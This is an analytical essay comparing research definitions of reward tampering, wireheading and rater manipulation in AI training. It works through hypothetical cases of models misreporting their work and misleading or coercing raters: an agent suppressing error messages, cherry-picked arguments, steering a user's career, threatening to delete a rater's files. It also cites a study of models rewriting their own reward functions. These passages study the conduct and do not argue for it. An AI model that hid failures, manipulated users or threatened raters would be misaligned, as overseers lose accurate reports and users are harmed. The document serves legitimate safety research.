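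Armstrong's main example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. It clearly wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, makes every barometer show high pressure, or threatens the people who decide what reward to send. It also wireheads if it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a terrible way to raise the pressure, but Armstrong doesn't count it as wireheading, because the AI has changed the world on the same scale as its goal.

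The domes show that the boundary is gradual. If they grew until they merged into one dome around the planet, the AI would no longer be wireheading, but no particular size marks the change. One commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be true, but it doesn't help an observer classify such domes if an AI did build them.

Armstrong's definition explicitly includes the threatened rater. The hidden error also fits, since a log is much smaller than the computer it describes. The cherry-picked argument resembles his example of teachers who prepare students for a test. He says this is usually not wireheading, because a teacher would use drilling and memorising anyway. Choosing supporting evidence is likewise a normal part of arguing, so the case is borderline at most.

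The steered user is hard to classify because whether the rating counts as a narrow channel depends on the chatbot's goal. If the goal was to give sound advice about gambling, the user's later rating is a narrow channel. If the goal was to improve the user's life, the chatbot has changed that life along with the rating, which is closer to filling the atmosphere with gas. The bundled bias involves no takeover of any channel. Armstrong accepts that such judgments depend on the goal someone has in mind, and describes wireheading as in the eye of the beholder. If an AI's only goal is to get the highest score in a game, manipulating the score achieves that goal and so isn't wireheading.

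### Mistaking the message for its subject

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why an agent might interfere. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. People send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world has pleased them. The agent can infer that it should bring about that thing again, or that it should cause the reward to be sent. No observation can rule out the second possibility.

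With ratings, the two candidate goals might be "make the software work" and "get a high rating". They agree whenever the rater judges correctly. If the software fails but the log looks fine, the rating is high, and the evidence supports the second goal. An agent that runs experiments to tell the two goals apart will therefore tend to learn to pursue high ratings. Cohen and colleagues argue that this gives the agent a reason to intervene in how people provide the reward, so that the reward no longer depends on what it was meant to measure.

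Threatening the rater is an obvious intervention of this kind. Hiding an error and steering a user also disconnect the rating from what is being rated. A cherry-picked argument does so only if writing a persuasive answer counts as intervening rather than as ordinary work. The account doesn't cover the bundled bias, since raters are still rewarding quality.

The argument concerns advanced agents that form hypotheses about their goals and plan accordingly. A language model can learn to mislead raters without doing either.

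### Influence on the training data

Hahm and colleagues define tampering most broadly, as a model in training influencing the preference data so that RLHF strengthens some undesired behaviour. The model doesn't need to know that it is being trained, and raters don't need to make any mistakes. The influence doesn't have to reach much of the data either. When they mixed 5% of comparisons that favoured the bias into ordinary preference data, selection with the resulting reward model amplified the bias about as much as with the original data.

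Read literally, this definition covers all five cases if the ratings become training data. A successful threat earns a high rating, and training on that rating makes threats more common. But the same is true of every other undesirable habit that raters reward, so almost any RLHF failure would count as "tampering".

Hahm and colleagues try to narrow the term. They describe reward hacking, which they say includes sycophancy, as a side effect of maximising reward, and reward tampering as manipulating the reward process to get more reward. They say alignment tampering instead reinforces targeted behaviours. In their experiments, however, the researchers chose the target. A model that acquired such a link between quality and bias by accident would have no target, and its training could look just like reward hacking.

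### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether each case counts as tampering under each definition, or as wireheading under Armstrong's. A star marks a verdict stated in the source for that case or a close equivalent. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Definition | Hidden error | Cherry-picked argument | Steered user | Bundled bias | Threatened rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
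| Everitt and colleagues: a condition fails | Yes, of the input | Depends on the conditions | Yes* | Depends on the conditions | Yes |
| Everitt's comment: the process changes | Yes, or gaming | Gaming | Yes* | Gaming | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans: the reward rule changes | No | No | No, the user changes* | No | No, the user changes |
| Kumar and colleagues: feedback is insecure | Yes, for approval* | Yes, for approval | Yes* | No | Yes |
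| Krakovna and Kumar: a route avoids the objective | Yes | Yes | Yes, by earlier standards | Mostly no | Yes |
| Armstrong: a narrow channel | Yes | Borderline | Borderline | No | Yes* |
| Cohen and colleagues: intervention in the reward | Yes | Borderline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hahm and colleagues: influence on the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes |

### Why the hidden error fits two descriptions

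Most of these definitions count the hidden error as tampering, but the theory that predicts it describes something closer to gaming. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the agent cannot change how the computer's state appears in the log or how the rater interprets the log. A failed installation with its errors suppressed is one of the states the agent can reach, and the rater overvalues the log that this state produces. Everitt and colleagues describe ordinary gaming the same way, as visiting states that the reward function rewards too highly.

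Everitt and colleagues also anticipated this difficulty. If an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera still records whatever is in front of it. If the picture counts as part of the state, the relationship between the state and the image is unchanged. But most people would say the agent had tampered with the camera's view. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the facts that matter to the task, such as where the diamonds are, rather than by the full state. By that standard, the agent that hides its error has tampered, because the log now looks the same whether the agent tried and failed or never tried.

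The command, the log and the rating are the same in both descriptions. The descriptions differ only in whether the suppression of errors is part of the state, $S_t$, or part of the settings, $\Theta^{O}_t$, that control the reward function's input. The modeller makes that choice, and the agent's behaviour does not determine it.

Both definitions can lead to the same remedy. One solution that Everitt and colleagues propose for input tampering is a reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions. For the installation agent, the rater would see the commands as well as the log. In Lang and colleagues' model, this gives the rater a more informative observation. Under either definition, the suppressed errors become visible if the rater has time to read the commands and understands them.

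Emmons and colleagues offer a definition that does not depend on an intended range. An assistant interferes with a person's observations if another available action would have given the person more information, with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing what happened. A full log is more informative than a silent one because anyone can delete its error messages, but nobody can recover them from the silent log. Hiding the error is therefore interference, as long as it changes nothing except the log.

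This definition is precise, but it covers useful editing as well as harmful concealment. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes interfere, for example to communicate something only it knows. It may also withhold details from someone who makes worse decisions when given all of them. A user with a log of several thousand lines may prefer an assistant that prints only the few that matter. That assistant also interferes under this definition, although it leaves out only what the user did not want to read.

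## Whether the line can be drawn when the instrument is a person

An assistant that trims a long log and one that hides an error both change what their user believes. Calling only the second one tampering requires separating proper from improper influence on the measuring instrument. There are several arguments that this is impossible when the instrument is a person.

### Every rating depends on influence

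A rating can carry information about an output only if the output changed something in the rater's mind, because otherwise the rater would have no basis for the rating. Kumar and colleagues likewise expect that an assistant will be able to influence any mechanism that gives it feedback. If tampering meant any influence on the rater, every informative rating would involve tampering.

A thermometer has to warm up to register warmth. Influence spoils a measurement only when it comes by the wrong route, such as from a candle under the bulb, and engineers can shield a thermometer from that. A rater is harder to shield, because evidence, flattery and threats all arrive through language. Kumar and colleagues point out that accidental tampering is easier to avoid when a task involves moving objects than when it involves talking to the supervisor.

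One could instead look at how the words affect the reader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, with manipulation, which compromises a person's reasoning. This distinction helps with simple cases, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes several that are hard to classify. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking give people no new information, yet they are not clearly manipulative. Someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can mislead them by mentioning real crashes. And a person under threat may reason well and choose the only acceptable option, so a test for compromised reasoning could miss a threatened rater.

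### From a clear explanation to a threat

Suppose a model has written a program that identifies leap years but gets 1900 wrong. It could send the rater any of these messages along with the program:

| Message | Are its factual claims true? | Does the rating reflect the rater's opinion of the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the program and says that it fails for 1900 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the failure in the last line of a long explanation | Yes | Yes |
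| Describes the tests that passed and leaves out the failure | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the program passed every test, when there were only two easy ones | Yes, but they mislead | Yes |
| Says that the program is right about 1900 | No | Yes |
| Says the same, and that only a bad programmer would doubt it | No | Perhaps not |
| Threatens to delete the rater's files unless the rating is high | Makes none about the program | No |

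Each message is only a little worse than the one before, and it would be easy to add more in between. Anyone who accepts one message and calls the next one tampering has to explain why such a small difference matters.

The series has some natural breaks. A false statement differs from an omission. Fear differs from error, because a frightened rater may give a high score to a program they know is bad, whereas a misled rater honestly reports a mistaken opinion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues draw another line, based on awareness. In their view, people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Manipulation probably requires that the person is at least partly unaware of it. There are several reasonable places to draw the line, and researchers choose different ones.

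A vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Armstrong accepted this about his barometer domes, and developers can forbid threats and allow clear explanations without deciding how to classify a buried warning. But this helps less with language models than with barometers, because much of what researchers have seen trained models do, such as picking convenient evidence or leaving out drawbacks, falls in the disputed middle.

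### When changing the person is the goal

When a user asks for a joke, the reply is meant to make them laugh, and their laughter is also the best measure of whether it succeeded. Similarly, a reply to a request for comfort fails if it leaves the user's mood unchanged.

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) gives an example in which only the goal changes. A tester presses a button if an AI seems to behave well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's owners want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, then the AI has done what its owners wanted by behaving in the same way.

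A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that whether any Goodhart failure has occurred also depends on the goal. This weakens the objection that what counts as tampering depends on the goal, because the same is true of every kind of failure, including ordinary mistakes. Once the owners have said what they want from the inspector, it is clear whether tampering has occurred.

Chatbots are harder to judge because developers usually want several things from them at once. Suppose a user's dog has died, and the chatbot eases the user's grief by inventing a vet's opinion that the dog felt no pain. Whether the reply deserves a high rating depends on how much comfort matters relative to accuracy, which the developer may never have decided.

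### Four baselines and one case

Another reply is to accept that all outputs influence people, and to compare the actual rating with the one the person would have given under better conditions. A hypothetical case shows how much this comparison depends on which conditions are chosen.

Lena plans to study law. A chatbot gives her complete and accurate information about careers in music, together with a thrilling description of a musician's life. She rates its recommendation 9 out of 10, becomes a musician, and is happy with her choice five years later.

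| Baseline | Whose rating counts | Rating | Was the influence proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Lena's, if a neutral careers adviser had given her the same facts | 6 | No |
| Unlimited time | Lena's, after checking every claim | 9 | Yes |
| Hindsight | Lena's, five years later | 9 | Yes |
| Natural development | Lena's, if she had never used the chatbot and had become a contented lawyer | 3 | No |

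If the chatbot had exaggerated her chances of joining an orchestra and she had got in anyway, the rating made with unlimited time would also fall, and only the rating made in hindsight would be favorable.

Each baseline has a weakness. Someone has to choose the reference policy, and an inspiring music teacher would be as reasonable a choice as a neutral adviser. Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy, which developers seldom know. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends partly on culture and on a person's stage of development.

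Natural development allows for people changing anyway, but "without the system" can mean many things. For a social media feed, Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether it means random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

Relying on a person's hindsight is a problem because the influence may have produced their later approval, as it would for Bob, the converted conspiracy theorist. Giving the person unlimited time corrects only the mistakes that checking can reveal.

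Giving the rater unlimited time and hindsight also fails in the clearest case, where someone has threatened the rater's files. A frightened rater will give the program a high rating however long they have to check it, and will do so again next year if the threat still stands, because more information can correct false beliefs but does not remove fear. Detecting the threat's effect requires comparing the rating with the one the rater would have given without the threat, and that comparison requires a reference policy.

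Developers could therefore use different baselines for different tasks. The judgment of a rater with unlimited time is a sensible baseline for a program. For coaching or teaching, where the purpose is to change the person, it makes more sense for the developer and user to agree on a baseline in advance.

The rater may also have had no settled opinion for the output to distort. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, they may choose A over B but give B a higher score on a rating scale. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100.

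A difference between the actual rating and the baseline may therefore reflect instability rather than influence. Researchers could ask each rater the same question twice to measure their ordinary variation, then discount any difference that is no larger. Even a steady drift is ambiguous. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises the possibility that people are settling on a considered view. Ghafouri and colleagues think ratings are most reliable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already hold stable views and can express them without distortion. Many comparisons in which one answer is clearly better probably meet these conditions, so baselines should work better for the leap-year program than for Lena's career.

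### Whether the model has to mean it

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. One could define tampering similarly, as influence that the model deliberately exerts on the rater. But selection during training can produce the same influence without any intent.

Suppose one in ten of a model's replies is misleading, purely by chance, and a reward model gives misleading replies the highest scores. The system generates 16 replies and sends the one with the highest score. The chance that the user receives a misleading reply is

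$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$$

The model did not reason about how to fool anyone, and the reward model only predicted ratings. Training the model on the same scores can make it regularly produce the kind of output that those scores selected.

Models that reason before answering can also mislead without a plan to do so. The forum post *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* points out that someone can mislead others without asking themselves how to deceive. Another post, *deep deceptiveness*, argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of a system's thoughts. If so, a developer who screened a model's reasoning for plans to deceive would miss some deceptive behaviour.

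Carroll, Chan and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. A definition without intent would cover a system that manipulates someone once while trying actions at random, which seems more like an accident. Including intent requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues avoid claims about a system's mind by saying that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective.

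One possible test is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. Researchers could tell the installation agent that the rater will see every command. If it then stopped suppressing errors, that would suggest it takes account of what the rater can see, whereas if it carried on, the behaviour might only be a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly distinguishes seeking reward from earning it, since a policy can reliably earn high reward without representing the concept of reward. That boundary is not sharp either, because models can be aware of their situation to different degrees.

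Planning does not have to lead to deception. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes an agent that plans ahead and learns a person's values from ratings, but acts to improve the true state of the world rather than the ratings. The post conjectures that this agent would not try to deceive the person. It would have a reason to keep the person well informed, because informed ratings reveal more about their values. The design does not require a definition of deception, so it avoids the question of where to draw the line. But it assumes the agent understands how the person's beliefs produce ratings, which is also the hard part of belief-aware training. It also assumes the person's values stay fixed, so it does not help in Lena's case.

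A model's intent doesn't affect whether a particular rating is accurate, but it helps predict what will happen after a fix. A model that plans around its raters may immediately find another way to mislead them, while one that misleads them out of learned habit would probably need more training to develop a new habit.

### Choosing a remedy

Developers who regard a misled rater as a case of gaming will try to improve the measurement with more time, more tests or better-qualified raters. Those who regard it as tampering will try to stop rewarding the model for its influence on people.

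*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests having users rate individual actions rather than their overall satisfaction. An action that later changes users' preferences then gains no reward from that change, though the change can still happen. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes that someone other than the person in the conversation should judge the model's behaviour. This judge has not spent weeks talking to the chatbot, but a cherry-picked argument could mislead the judge as easily as the user.

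Better measurement may not be enough if the model's outputs also become harder to judge, as the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that this tends to happen as agents become more capable, even without any strategy on their part, because their work becomes more complicated. In the paper's "Goodhart regime", the agent exploits a fixed evaluation system, so improving the system helps. In its "Campbell regime", the agent puts some of its effort into producing work that is harder to evaluate, and may weaken the evaluation faster than developers can improve it.

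Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that agents enter the Campbell regime once they pass some level of capability. Greater capability could then leave developers worse off for a time. Developers can still test whether better measurement is enough in a particular case by adding checks, retraining the model and seeing whether the gap between ratings and correctness stays closed.

### Whether Goodhart's law needs a fifth category

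*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the adversarial kind, an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure causes the failure. The paper covers corrupted measurements under both causal and adversarial Goodhart. The causal kind includes "metric manipulation", as when a teacher changes students' grades. The adversarial kind includes the cobra effect, in which someone offers an agent a reward for raising a measure and the agent manipulates it. A misled rater is a case of metric manipulation if one treats the model as the developer's tool, or of a cobra effect if one treats it as a separate agent.

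The fit is not perfect, because metric manipulation in their diagram changes only the measure, whereas a false belief about a drug dose can also injure the rater. Adding an arrow from the measurement to the goal would represent this without a new category.

Changed preferences are a bigger problem for the classification, because all four kinds assume a fixed goal. Suppose the developer wants Lena to be satisfied by whatever standards she currently holds. If the chatbot changes those standards, her rating still matches the developer's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relationship between goal and measure, which has not happened here. If the chatbot did something wrong, it was not a Goodhart failure, so adding a fifth category would not help.

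### Reporting incidents

The choice of label can also change how many incidents a company reports. Williams and colleagues avoided the term "feedback tampering" for their chatbots because it seemed better suited to deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as changes in their values. They acknowledge that the mathematics allows either description. If two companies each found a hundred false booking confirmations, one could therefore report a hundred cases of tampering and the other none.

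Requiring intent would probably lower the count further, since intent is hard to prove. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, US financial regulators require intent for a finding of market manipulation, but UK regulators do not.

Reports would be easier to compare if they described what the model did, what the rater could see, how the rating compared with a later check, and whether correct information changed the rater's mind. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the scoring of AI evaluations must capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming or subversion. A report could state which of these two requirements the scoring failed to meet.

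Developers should not ignore gaming just because it seems less serious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment that trained models on a series of tasks increasingly easy to game. In less than 1% of cases, the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so, but further training against gaming did not eliminate this behavior. According to the review, such a sequence may not arise naturally.

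### The view that only the gap matters

A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* questioned the purpose of separating wireheading from other reward hacking. The commenter thought developers should address both in the same way, by making the reward match their real goals or by combining enough measures that exploiting any one of them brings little benefit. On this view, Everitt's broadest category, which he calls reward hacking or reward corruption, is sufficient.

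This is right for deciding how far to trust a set of ratings. In the equations of Lang and colleagues, if a policy looks 1.5 points better than it is, the evaluation error is the same whatever the cause.

Another comment replied that different failures may need different remedies. Suppose raters approve 80% of the work of two systems, but only 60% of each system's work is correct. One system hides its mistakes, and the other frightens its raters. An extra hour of checking might reduce approval of the first to 65% and leave the second at 80%. Both systems start with the same 20-point gap between approval and correctness, so the developer would need to know its cause to predict whether more checking would help.

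Measuring the gap also requires deciding whose standards define the truth. The gap is zero if we use the standards Lena held after five years, by which her rating of 9 was accurate, and six points if we use those of the lawyer she would otherwise have become.
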